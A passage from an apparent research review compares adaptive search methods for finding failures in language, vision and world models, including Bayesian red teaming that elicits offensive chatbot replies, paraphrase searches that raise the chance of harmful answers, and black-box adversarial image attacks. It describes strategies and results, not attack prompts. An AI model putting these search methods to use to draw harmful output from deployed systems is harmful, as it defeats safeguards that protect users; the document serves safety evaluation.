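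Ranking would also be more practical with a code of 64 numbers than with a full embedding. Linear rules could start to exclude codes after 65 queries, but quadratic rules, which have 2,144 features, couldn't do so within 500. Agarwal and colleagues tried several Gaussian-process kernels for choosing codes but no ranking method.

BOReFT's Gaussian process compares codes instead of texts, so it treats two codes that produce the same text as different inputs. *Acquisition Function-Guided Generation for Bayesian Optimization over Discrete Spaces* avoids this by fitting the surrogate to the sequences themselves. For molecules, its kernel compares chemical fingerprints. The acquisition function guides the generation of new candidates. *Generative Models as Adaptive Trust Regions for Discrete Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) also combines a generative model with Bayesian optimisation, using the model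 as the trust region. *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) applies Bayesian optimisation to system prompts, using a representation that changes during the search.

How a method writes its candidates may matter more than how it chooses between them. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, MIPROv2, which uses Bayesian search to choose instructions and examples, raised accuracy on the formula task from 67.5% to 69.5%. A method without a surrogate reached 85.5%. It gave a language model the best prompt so far and a summary of its errors, asked for several rewrites, and kept the best one. Zhu and colleagues used the same model to write prompts across their own methods, but not necessarily for MIPROv2, so part of the gap may come from a better model.

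## Failure searches on language models

Researchers have tested Bayesian optimisation and similar searches on real language models, but have mostly compared them with random choice rather than with methods that learn a ranking. In most of these experiments, they also tried to collect many failures rather than find the single worst input. The results still show how much an adaptive search can gain and whether similar prompts get similar scores.

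### Bayesian red teaming

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In 2023, Lee and colleagues tested their Bayesian red teaming method mainly on BlenderBot-3B, a small chatbot that is now mostly of historical interest. The failure rates they reported are a poor guide to current models, but their comparison of search methods is still useful.

Each search starts from a pool of prompts drawn from collections of conversations or generated by another language model. A Gaussian process predicts the offensiveness score from a prompt's embedding. The search then picks the next prompts by expected improvement, with a penalty for wording that overlaps with failures already found. A second version also edits prompts, using one Gaussian process to choose a promising prompt and another to choose which words to replace.

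The table shows the share of 20,000 queries that produced a failure. The last column is a rough ceiling for any method that only selects from the pool. It is the number of failures in the pool, estimated from the random-choice result, divided by 20,000.

| Pool | Prompts | Random choice | Gaussian process | With edits | Ceiling without edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Bloom | 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 10.3% | 39.1% | 40% |
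| Written by OPT-66B | 500,000 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 70.8% | 100% |
| ConvAI2 | 116,000 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 44.0% | 6% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8% | 7.0% | 41.3% | 9% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | 25.2% | 50.2% | 65.2% | 79% |

On the Bloom pool, the Gaussian process tried 2% of the prompts and found about a quarter of the failures. The gains on ConvAI2 and Empathetic Dialogues look smaller because the search found roughly two thirds and four fifths of all the failures in those pools, respectively, and was running out of new ones. Editing avoids this limit by creating new prompts.

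The failures were also slightly more varied than those from random choice, so the search didn't get its numbers by repeating one failure.

An evaluator who wants only one failure from the Bloom pool doesn't need these search methods, since 500 random queries have a 98% chance of finding one. The budget of 20,000 queries is 40 times larger, and a Gaussian process has much less data to learn from in a short search.

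Lee and colleagues didn't test a rank-based optimiser. AdaRankOpt in its original form would probably have done badly, because it is little better than random search with full embeddings. But they could have made a fair comparison by replacing the Gaussian process with a neural network trained on the order of the scores, using the same pool and budget.

### What a cheap classifier adds

The classifier that scores BlenderBot's replies can also rate a prompt without running the chatbot. This rating is side information that takes very little compute and may predict the reply's score. In one method, Lee and colleagues sorted the pool by this rating and queried the prompts at the top. In another, they added the rating to the embedding as an extra coordinate for the Gaussian process.

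| Pool and model | Random choice | Sorting by rating | Gaussian process | Gaussian process with rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom, BlenderBot-3B | 0.8% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 12.4% |
| OPT-66B, BlenderBot-3B | 4.2% | 41.5% | 11.4% | 52.5% |
| Real Toxicity Prompts, GPT-3 | 34.1% | 24.0% | 50.6% | 59.1% |

On the OPT-66B pool, sorting by the rating found almost four times as many failures as the Gaussian process without the rating. Sorting did better even though it learns nothing from the chatbot's answers, while the Gaussian process used a long embedding and thousands of past scores. The rating's correlation with the final score was 0.46 on this pool but only 0.24 on the Bloom pool, where sorting did worse than the Gaussian process.

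In the GPT-3 row, with 10,000 queries and a different classifier, sorting by the rating did worse than random choice, but adding the same rating to the Gaussian process improved its results. Sorting assumes that a higher rating means a worse outcome. The Gaussian process learns from the results how the rating relates to the score, so it can benefit from the rating even when that assumption is wrong.

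AdaRankOpt couldn't make much use of such a rating, because it would drop the rule "higher rating is worse" after the first misordered pair.

Part of the classifier's success against BlenderBot may come from how the experiment defined failure. The classifier read the prompt and the reply together, so an offensive prompt could raise the score whatever the chatbot answered. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after removing offensive prompts. On the Bloom pool, the Gaussian process with the rating fell from 12.4% to 6.4%, and the version that also edits fell from 41.2% to 15.6%. Random choice fell only from 0.8% to 0.6%. The adaptive searches kept a large advantage, but many of their original finds seem to have depended on offensive prompts.

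### The best and worst prompt formats

A prompt's layout can also make a model fail. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options while keeping the words the same. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%.

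Their method, FormatSpread, looks for the formats with the highest and lowest accuracy. A format's accuracy is an average over up to 1,000 test questions, so measuring 320 formats in full would take 320,000 queries. FormatSpread saves queries with Thompson sampling:

1. For each format, keep a probability distribution over its true accuracy, based on the questions tried so far.
2. Draw one plausible accuracy from each distribution.
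3. Test the format with the highest draw on 20 more questions and update its distribution.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone, then do the same for the lowest accuracy, reusing the earlier results.

A format that got 10 of its first 20 questions right could plausibly have a true accuracy of 70%, so it will sometimes produce the highest draw. Once it has got 100 of 200 right, it almost never will, so the search stops testing mediocre formats as results accumulate.

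With 51,200 queries, Thompson sampling found a gap between the best and worst formats within 1 percentage point of the true gap. Dividing the queries evenly came within 4 points, and an upper confidence bound rule, though adaptive, came only within 11. Sclar and colleagues gave the bound a large exploration bonus, about 60 points for a format tested on 80 questions halfway through the search. A bonus that large would outweigh most differences between formats, but it doesn't fully explain why the rule did worse than an even split.

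On GPT-3.5, with 40,000 queries per task, the median gap over 53 tasks was 6.4 points and the largest was 56. On LLaMA-2-70B, the median was 17 points and the largest was 88. Both models date from 2023, so current ones may be less sensitive to layout.

Sclar and colleagues describe FormatSpread as Bayesian optimisation, but it treats formats as unrelated, so a bad result for one format doesn't lower its estimate for a similar one. It saves queries only by dividing them well among the formats.

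They did not rely on similarity because of the results of a separate test. They took sequences of three formats, each one small change away from the last, and checked how often accuracy rose twice or fell twice. This should happen often if accuracy changes smoothly, and a third of the time if the three accuracies are unrelated. It happened 32.4% of the time on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on the others.

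This is also evidence against simple ranking rules. If each feature of a format raised or lowered accuracy by a fixed amount, as a linear rule assumes, changing two different features in turn would move accuracy in the same direction about half the time, not a third of the time.

However, the test can't distinguish a rough score from a nearly flat one with noise, because random error alone also produces a figure of one third. Sclar and colleagues measured each accuracy on 250 questions, and most small changes made a difference of less than 5 points. The separator after a label did matter on its own in 22% of tasks, where at least two choices of separator gave accuracy ranges that didn't overlap. A surrogate that learned the effect of separators could have saved queries on those tasks, but learning the effect of capital letters wouldn't have helped, because they never had such a clear effect.

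### Rewording a prompt

Rewording a prompt can affect a model's performance as much as changing its layout. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a benchmark and compared the models' answers with GPT-4's. A score of 50 means the two were equally good. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29 across all wordings, 55 with the best wording of each request and 9 with the worst. Some of that range may be due to chance, because the scores are noisy.

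The study suggests that results from earlier models would hardly help an evaluator predict the worst wording for a new one. Cao and colleagues compared seven models' rankings of the wordings and report a Kendall's W (a measure of agreement) of 0.238, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.11 between two models. W is 0.443 for the three Llama models, but it tends to be higher when it covers fewer models, and this value corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.16. Cao and colleagues also could not identify the worst wording from the models' internal states or from a prompt's perplexity (how unexpected its words are to the model).

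*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measures how rewording a request changes the probability of a harmful answer. A language model wrote 25 ordinary rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the worst rewrite raised the probability that the model Phi-4 gives a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. This is the worst of 25 rewrites, so it overstates the effect of a typical one, but shifts of several orders of magnitude occurred across the models tested.

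Measuring probabilities this small by plain sampling takes too many samples. Angell and colleagues alter the model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, and correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs the model's weights, so an evaluator who can only query the model can't use it.

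These results are a problem for any surrogate that treats paraphrases as nearly identical inputs. Taking logarithms wouldn't solve it, because the base-10 logarithm of the score still jumps from about −6 to −0.7 between two prompts with almost the same meaning.

### Searches on newer models

Wording effects transfer poorly between models, but question difficulty seems to transfer better. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this by training a Gaussian process on other models' results before the search starts, so its initial predictions already partly reflect which questions are hard. The search then considers only questions whose predicted score is high enough to suggest a failure, and queries the one with the most uncertain prediction.

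The main target was Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested in ten runs of 100 queries each. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. In some versions, a language model wrote new questions instead of choosing them from the benchmark.

| How the search got its questions | StrategyQA, failures | GSM8K, failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the benchmark | 17.3% | 7.0% |
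| Gaussian process choice from the benchmark | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| New questions, no guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| New questions modelled on random examples | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| New questions modelled on examples the Gaussian process chose | 40.3% | 27.7% |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the choice of examples. Good examples nearly doubled the failures on StrategyQA and more than quadrupled them on GSM8K. But when Huang, Zeng and colleagues also made the generator switch topics for variety, the failure rate on StrategyQA fell to 26.0%, below the result with no guidance.

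They report gains on other models too, such as 18.9% against 5.1% for GPT-5 on StrategyQA-style questions. One baseline in that comparison looks odd, though, because unguided questions from the same generator made Gemini 2.5 Flash fail 30.3% of the time but Gemma 3, a weaker model, only 20.5%.

In the failure searches, Huang, Zeng and colleagues compare their method only with random methods. They omit an obvious baseline, which is to query the questions that other models most often got wrong, much as Lee and colleagues sorted prompts by a classifier's rating. Without that baseline, it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the search and how much from the other models' results. The choice of these source models also matters. When the researchers used the process to estimate a model's overall accuracy, badly matched source models increased the error by up to a hundredfold.

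Other recent searches use a language model to choose what to test next. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI assistants that answer questions about meetings. A planning model uses the results so far to choose the next kinds of question, such as who made a statement or which decisions the group reached. A judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness, and a score of 3 or below on either counts as a failure.

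With 200 questions per transcript, the full search found failures in 7.1% of answers. Choosing the kinds of question at random gave 2.9%, and writing all 200 questions in advance gave 4.5%. The full search and the random version found about the same number of failures in the first round, but by the fifteenth round the full search had found 3.5 times as many. This suggests that the full search was learning from the results.

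The search also used an upper confidence bound to show the planner which kinds of question looked promising. Removing it lowered the failure rate only to 6.2%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Reading the past results may give the planner most of the information it needs, but with only five transcripts the test could easily have missed a real effect.

A search like this can also learn to favour inputs whose answers the judge wrongly flags as failures. In a separate test, about 85% of the failures the judge flagged were real, but that test included many deliberately flawed answers. The share of real failures will be lower when only a few per cent of answers fail, so an evaluator should check the flagged failures by hand.

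*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies an upper confidence bound to a tree of questions. Each question can lead to follow-ups, and the search favours questions whose follow-ups often produce errors or that it has rarely tried. Some follow-ups are small variations and others move to new topics. On Llama-3.1-8B, 71% to 90% of the questions produced errors, depending on which benchmark supplied the first questions. AutoDetect, an earlier automated method, reached 38% to 67%, and PAIR, which repeatedly refines a prompt, reached 35% to 46%. The three methods also write their questions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tree search.

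Despite its lower figure, PAIR might be enough for an evaluator who needs only one failure per starting question, because its attempts eventually succeeded 90% to 99% of the time.

*CART* (2026) also finds that adaptive search reveals model-specific weaknesses that replaying a fixed set of test prompts tends to miss. In the meeting experiments, only 11.8% of the questions that made one of the three assistants fail also made all five models in a follow-up test fail. The strongest assistant's failures recurred on weaker models from the same company about half the time, but the weaker models' failures recurred on the strongest one only 17% to 20% of the time. Old failures are therefore a reasonable starting point for a search on a stronger model, though most of them won't make it fail.

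None of these searches on newer models includes RankOpt, AdaRankOpt or a surrogate trained on ranks. Where the score is only right or wrong, as in *ProEval* and *ProbeLLM*, ranks would give a surrogate no extra information. The failures were also fairly common. Even in the meeting experiments, the random version failed about once in 35 questions, so the results are weak evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000.

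### Forecasting failures too rare to find

For failures that rare, an evaluator can try to predict how bad the worst prompt will be without finding it. Jones and colleagues forecast this from a regular pattern in the highest elicitation probabilities. Suppose that among 1,000 random prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its size. They assume that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The exponent would then be about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1.8 for the worst of 100,000. The latter is a probability of about 1.7%.

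Forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, made from evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts.

Most of these tests used the model's probabilities for a specific harmful answer. An evaluator who sees only the answers has to sample each prompt repeatedly, and 100 answers to each of 100 prompts takes 10,000 queries. Angell and colleagues replace the specific answer with an estimate that covers any harmful answer, but their method needs the weights. They also tested their forecasts under easier conditions, using a random 30% of their rewrites to predict the worst case among the other 70%, so almost every request had versions in both groups.

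Forecasts can also help plan a search. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether an evaluator with a fixed computing budget should generate test prompts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or many more with the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often better. They were right 79% of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

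## Failure searches on vision models and world models

A world model predicts what will happen after an action, and its input can be as simple as a list of starting positions. Such inputs suit search methods better than prompts do, because the inputs have few coordinates and the evaluator knows which changes to them are small.

Shi and colleagues search for starting positions from which a world model predicts badly. Their main test uses PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block towards a goal. Each input consists of the horizontal and vertical positions of the agent, the block and the goal. The six coordinates can each take five values, giving 15,625 combinations. Of these, 12,016 keep the block far enough from both the agent and the goal. To score an input, they run the simulator and the model on eight random seeds and average the four largest prediction errors. They penalise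 inputs for which hardly anything moves.

### Changing one coordinate at a time

The BasinLens method draws its candidates from two sources. A Gaussian process with an upper confidence bound proposes the 16 most promising inputs anywhere on the list. BasinLens also takes the four worst inputs found so far and lists every valid input that differs from one of them in a single coordinate, up to 24 for each.

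It then ranks all these candidates by their upper confidence bound plus small adjustments, the largest of which favours single-coordinate changes. A candidate that comes from an input that scored two standard deviations above average gains 0.2, while one that comes only from the Gaussian process loses 0.3. Leaving aside the other adjustments, the second candidate therefore needs a bound about half a standard deviation higher to rank above the first.

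The table shows how many of 64 runs found an input that scored at least 1.60.

| Inputs tried | Random search | Gaussian process | BasinLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 9.4% | 6.2% |
| 32 | 4.7% | 23.4% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 10.9% | 40.6% | 54.7% |

The plain Gaussian process was slightly ahead with 16 or 32 inputs, so BasinLens took the lead only in the second half of the search. Its lead at 64 inputs is uncertain. The two methods had the same outcome in 37 of the 64 paired runs. Of the other 27, BasinLens alone succeeded in 18 and the Gaussian process alone in 9. A fair coin would give a split at least that favourable to BasinLens 6.1% of the time (p = 0.061).

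The evidence is stronger for the average best score, which was 1.572 for BasinLens, 1.547 for the Gaussian process and 1.512 for random search. The difference between BasinLens and the Gaussian process has a p-value of 0.0027. This test is more sensitive because it also counts differences between runs that ended on the same side of the threshold, but those differences don't matter to an evaluator who only needs to cross it.

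### Where simpler searches did as well

Shi and colleagues also tested the cross-entropy method, which uses only the order of the scores, on a list of 431 PushT inputs. A run succeeded if it found any of the worst 5%.

| Method | 8 queries | 16 queries | 32 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 36.1% | 56.2% | 82.8% |
| Cross-entropy method | 32.6% | 57.2% | 81.1% |
| Gaussian process | 47.5% | 68.9% | 80.1% |
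| BasinLens | 45.5% | 67.2% | 80.3% |
| BasinLens with a quadratic model | 51.2% | 86.9% | 96.1% |

The cross-entropy method did no better than random search, but this is weak evidence against ranking because the version tested was close to random. It draws one input at a time and favours inputs near the top 35% of those tried so far, but every untried input keeps a weight of at least 0.15 out of a maximum of 1. If 20 of the 431 inputs had a weight of 0.6 and the rest had 0.15, only about one draw in six would land on those 20.

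The best method on this list replaces the Gaussian process with a quadratic polynomial. A quadratic suits PushT well because the squared distance between the agent and the block is quadratic in their coordinates. AdaRankOpt's quadratic rules might therefore suit this task too, although nobody has tried them on it. With six coordinates, they could start to exclude inputs after 28 queries. Noise in the scores would probably make the search move to more complex rules soon afterwards.

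In PointMaze, a navigation task with 480 inputs, a simpler search based on an upper confidence bound was much worse than random search at finding the very worst inputs. With 32 queries, it found one of the five worst in only 0.8% of runs, compared with 29.7% for random search. It found one of the worst 10% in 99.2% of runs, compared with 96.1% for random search, so it seems to have stayed in a moderately bad region.

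The way it measured similarity may explain this. One part of each input is a reset seed, an arbitrary label from 0 to 11 that fixes the starting state. The surrogate divides this label by 64 and treats it as a coordinate, so two inputs that differ only in their seed always have a similarity of at least 0.95. If some starting states are much worse than others, the surrogate can hardly learn which ones. Another version looked for candidates with the same seed as the worst inputs found so far, and it found one of the five worst inputs in 35.9% of runs.

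In four tests with Atari games, random search or the upper confidence bound did at least as well as the structured search, but each test had only four or eight runs. Shi and colleagues conclude that single-coordinate changes help most when the coordinates have different meanings and affect the score jointly. They caution that they can't isolate the cause because the model, task and scoring method all changed between tests.

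### Re-testing the failures

Because scores are noisy, the highest one tends to overstate how bad its input is. Suppose 64 inputs all have a true score of 1.0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest observed score will be about 1.23 on average. If the true scores also vary, with the same standard deviation as the noise, about half of the highest-scoring input's lead over the average is due to noise. Scoring that input again on fresh seeds removes the bias, because the new noise did not affect which input was selected.

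Shi and colleagues retested the inputs found by 128 BasinLens searches of a list of 576. The searches returned 27 different inputs, and the 24 with complete results on 16 fresh seeds averaged 1.311, compared with 1.186 for the simulator's default start. During the searches, the best scores had averaged about 1.4. Selection on noisy scores would produce a drop like the one from 1.4 to 1.311, although those two averages don't cover exactly the same runs. On fresh seeds, the inputs from random search averaged 1.292 and those from the Gaussian process averaged 1.278, so all three methods found about equally bad inputs.

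Re-testing ten finalists with 16 fresh rollouts each takes 160 rollouts, less than a third of the 512 needed to try 64 inputs at eight rollouts per query.

The second check is whether a failure survives a small change to the input. Shi and colleagues took the eight highest-scoring inputs from a separate list of 3,510, moved one coordinate at a time by one grid step, and scored the results on fresh seeds. The neighbouring inputs averaged 1.252, compared with 0.608 around eight middling inputs and 0.546 around eight random ones. All eight neighbourhoods of the top inputs scored above all eight middling ones, which gives the lowest p-value possible in this test, 1 in 12,870. The difference was smaller with another set of seeds, 0.997 against about 0.65.

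These failures therefore form regions rather than isolated points, which helps explain why a surrogate could find them. However, the neighbourhoods can overlap, so the eight finds may include fewer than eight separate failures.

In one example, changing only the agent's start, with the block and the goal fixed, was enough to make the model predict that the block would end up 11% further from the goal than it began, instead of 6% closer. The predicted outcome was worse from the new start in 63 of 64 paired rollouts.

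### Text attributes and generated images

An evaluator of an image classifier can search over text descriptions and generate the images with a text-to-image model. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) took this approach, using combinatorial testing to choose a subset of descriptions that covers the combinations of attributes well. In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues replaced that fixed plan with an adaptive search.

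They tested a classifier that recognises dogs in a standard set of photographs with more than 99% accuracy. Their descriptions combine five attributes: four kinds of weather, seven locations, day or night, eight coat colours and three viewpoints. Excluding impossible combinations, such as sunshine at night, leaves 1,032 descriptions. For each one, Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated pictures until 50 passed an automatic check that they matched the description. The score was the classifier's accuracy on those 50 pictures, so a lower score meant a worse failure.

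Le Coz and colleagues first computed the accuracy for every combination, which took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, or 12 minutes per combination. They then compared search methods by looking up these accuracies.

Their surrogate is a Lasso, a linear regression that shrinks weak effects to zero. They chose it over a random forest and two other models because it predicted best from few results. After trying ten random combinations, the search repeatedly picks the combination with the greatest predicted improvement. A Lasso gives no uncertainty estimate, so this seems to mean picking the combination with the lowest predicted accuracy. The method does no deliberate exploration and is Bayesian optimisation only in a loose sense.

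It still found all 103 of the worst 10% of combinations by accuracy. This took about 300 evaluations according to one passage and about 40% of the list, or 413, according to another. Random search would find about 30 of them in 300 evaluations and would have to try almost the whole list to find them all. A genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the best combinations so far, came second, and combinatorial testing was hardly better than random search.

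The success of a linear model suggests that the attributes act fairly independently. If blue dogs are hard to recognise in the city, they are probably hard to recognise on the beach too. This is encouraging for ranking-based search, because a linear model of accuracy is also a linear ranking rule. The five attributes have only 19 independent features, so linear rules could start to exclude combinations after about 20 queries. But an accuracy of 80% measured on 50 pictures has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. The order of similar combinations is therefore partly random, which could cause errors in AdaRankOpt's search.

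Le Coz and colleagues also used the same stored accuracies throughout and did not re-test the worst combinations on new images, so some of these combinations probably look worse than they are. Others may score badly because of a fault in the image generator. For example, nearly all the images of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night came out as cartoons, while the same prompt with snow gave realistic ones. Le Coz and colleagues warn that a search that learns from other combinations can miss one that fails for a reason the others don't share.

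### Searches over rendered scenes

Later studies have used 3D rendering, which gives more control over the scene and an exact record of what is in it. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026) rendered car interiors and varied features such as the seat belt, the lighting and the direction a child seat faces. Models answered fixed questions about each picture. A genetic algorithm searched for scenes that caused mistakes, with a second objective that rewarded variety.

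Each run covered roughly 480 to 610 scenes, about the same as a 500-query budget. The table gives the share of scenes that caused at least one mistake and the share that caused serious ones, meaning a weighted score of about 0.8 or less out of 1. A score that low takes around two mistakes on safety-related features.

| System | Any mistake: genetic / random | Serious mistakes: genetic / random |
|---|---|---|
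| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2% / 71.7% | 10.5% / 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% / 38.2% | 15.2% / 1.5% |
| BMW prototype | 66.5% / 37.2% | 20.8% / 5.7% |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 61.7% / 30.0% | 14.2% / 2.3% |

The genetic algorithm's advantage grew as failures became rarer. At a threshold of 0.7, random search found almost no failures on three of the four systems, while 1.7% to 3.8% of the genetic algorithm's scenes on those systems were failures. Genetic algorithms rely mainly on how inputs rank by score, so this is some evidence that ranking alone can guide a search on current vision models. Sorokin and colleagues did not run a Bayesian search for comparison.

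They also rebuilt 53 of the scenes in a real car. For 89% of the features, the lighter BMW prototype was either right on both the original and rebuilt scenes or wrong on both. Since it probably got most features right both times, this figure doesn't show what share of the failures recurred in the real car.

Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, searched scenes with 13 to 69 parameters, such as lighting, furniture layout and body pose. They ran six search methods, including CMA-ES, TuRBO, a genetic algorithm and random search, on each trained network, with a million queries per method. After ordinary training, networks that estimate the positions of human joints had a median error of 16 millimetres, but an error of 742 millimetres on the worst scenes found.

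Queries took very little time here, since the software can generate a million scenes in two minutes to an hour. The study therefore gives little evidence about which method would win with 500 queries. It does show that two models that look equally safe after a short search may have very different worst cases. On three of the four tasks, weak searches barely distinguished ordinary networks from ones trained to resist bad cases, while strong searches found clear differences.

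Nugent and Deng couldn't tell whether they had found the true worst case, even after a million queries, because they knew no limit on how sharply the error can change. The worst scenes also differed between networks. Two of 15 networks trained in the same way made errors above 40 degrees on some scenes when estimating the slope of a surface. The other networks' errors on those scenes averaged only 15.7 degrees.

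An evaluator can instead fix all the queries in advance, as Sarkar (2026) proposes in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*. A balanced plan varies several attributes at once, and an analysis of variance then estimates how much each one affects the error. Sarkar suggests that eight pictures can be enough for five attributes with two values each. A plan that small can't separate the effect of one attribute from the joint effect of two others, so the evaluator may misidentify the cause of the errors. In the two experiments with flaws planted in the training data, the analysis identified the flaws, but it used 5,000 and 400 pictures. This approach is better for explaining common failures than for finding rare ones.

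Researchers have also extended adaptive search to questions and prompts. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains a model to ask increasingly complex questions about images. *MineTheGap* (2025) searches for prompts that expose bias in image generators. In each round, it keeps the top-ranked prompts, mutates them and adds random new ones so that the search doesn't converge on one kind of prompt.

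### Changing pixels

A different kind of test alters an image's pixels slightly until the classifier changes its answer. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, far more than a scene description. The table shows roughly how many queries ranking rules need before they can exclude any candidate, although they may need fewer on a grid of fixed values.

| Input | Features for linear rules | Queries, linear rules | Queries, quadratic rules |
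|---|---|---|---|
| PushT positions | 6 | 7 | 28 |
| Simplest chair scenes | 13 | 14 | 105 |
| Dog attributes | 19 | 20 | 151 |
| Most detailed chair scenes | 69 | 70 | 2,485 |
| Raw pixels | 150,528 | 150,529 | 11 billion |

AdaRankOpt is therefore practical for the smaller scene descriptions but useless on raw pixels. A Gaussian process also works poorly on pixels unless the evaluator first reduces the number of coordinates.

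As early as 2019, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* compared Bayesian optimisation on this task with other methods, including NES, an evolution strategy. The Bayesian method had the highest success rate below 200 queries. With more queries, it still beat NES on two networks. Above 1,000 queries, two other methods did better.

Evolution strategies can also be quick. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019) changed images in tiles instead of pixel by pixel and allowed up to 10,000 queries per image. Its simplest strategy, which keeps a change only if it improves the score, had a median of about 60 queries and succeeded on 95% to 97% of images. CMA-ES had a median of about 230 to 260 but succeeded on 99%. These figures come from a separate experiment, so they don't show which method is faster. The same paper found that Powell's method, a classical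 optimiser, did worse than random search because its start-up phase takes queries in proportion to the number of dimensions, an obstacle AdaRankOpt would also face.

*Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) reduces the number of dimensions before applying Bayesian optimisation. It first locates the parts of an image that most influence the classifier, then lays a coarse grid over them. For large images the grid is four by four, so the search controls only 16 numbers, which the method blends smoothly across the pixels. Finding the influential parts requires access to the network's internals, but an evaluator without that access could lay the same grid over the whole image.

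With 10,000 changes per image, the method made the classifier give a different answer at least once for every large image tested. More than half of the changes succeeded, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would save queries when failures are rare. The main comparison is with other methods that use the network's internals, not with evolution strategies or random search.

Searches over small pixel changes and searches over scene changes find different kinds of failure. Almost any image may have a slightly altered copy that fools a classifier, but that copy may never occur in ordinary use. A rendered scene has a known correct answer and can correspond to a real situation. A search that uses a learned image generator can lose this advantage by drifting towards unrealistic pictures. In *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (2020), a guided search needed fewer pictures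 than random sampling to find 1,000 failures, but fewer of its pictures were valid. Its score also took so much computation that random sampling needed less overall.

When a few meaningful coordinates describe the input, a Gaussian process or even a linear model is a sensible first choice, and a ranking method is plausible if the scores have little noise. For pixels, the evidence favours evolution strategies or Bayesian optimisation on a coarse grid. A search can only find failures that the evaluator's chosen coordinates can describe. For example, a search over weather, location, time, colour and viewpoint can't test whether the classifier fails on dogs wearing a coat.
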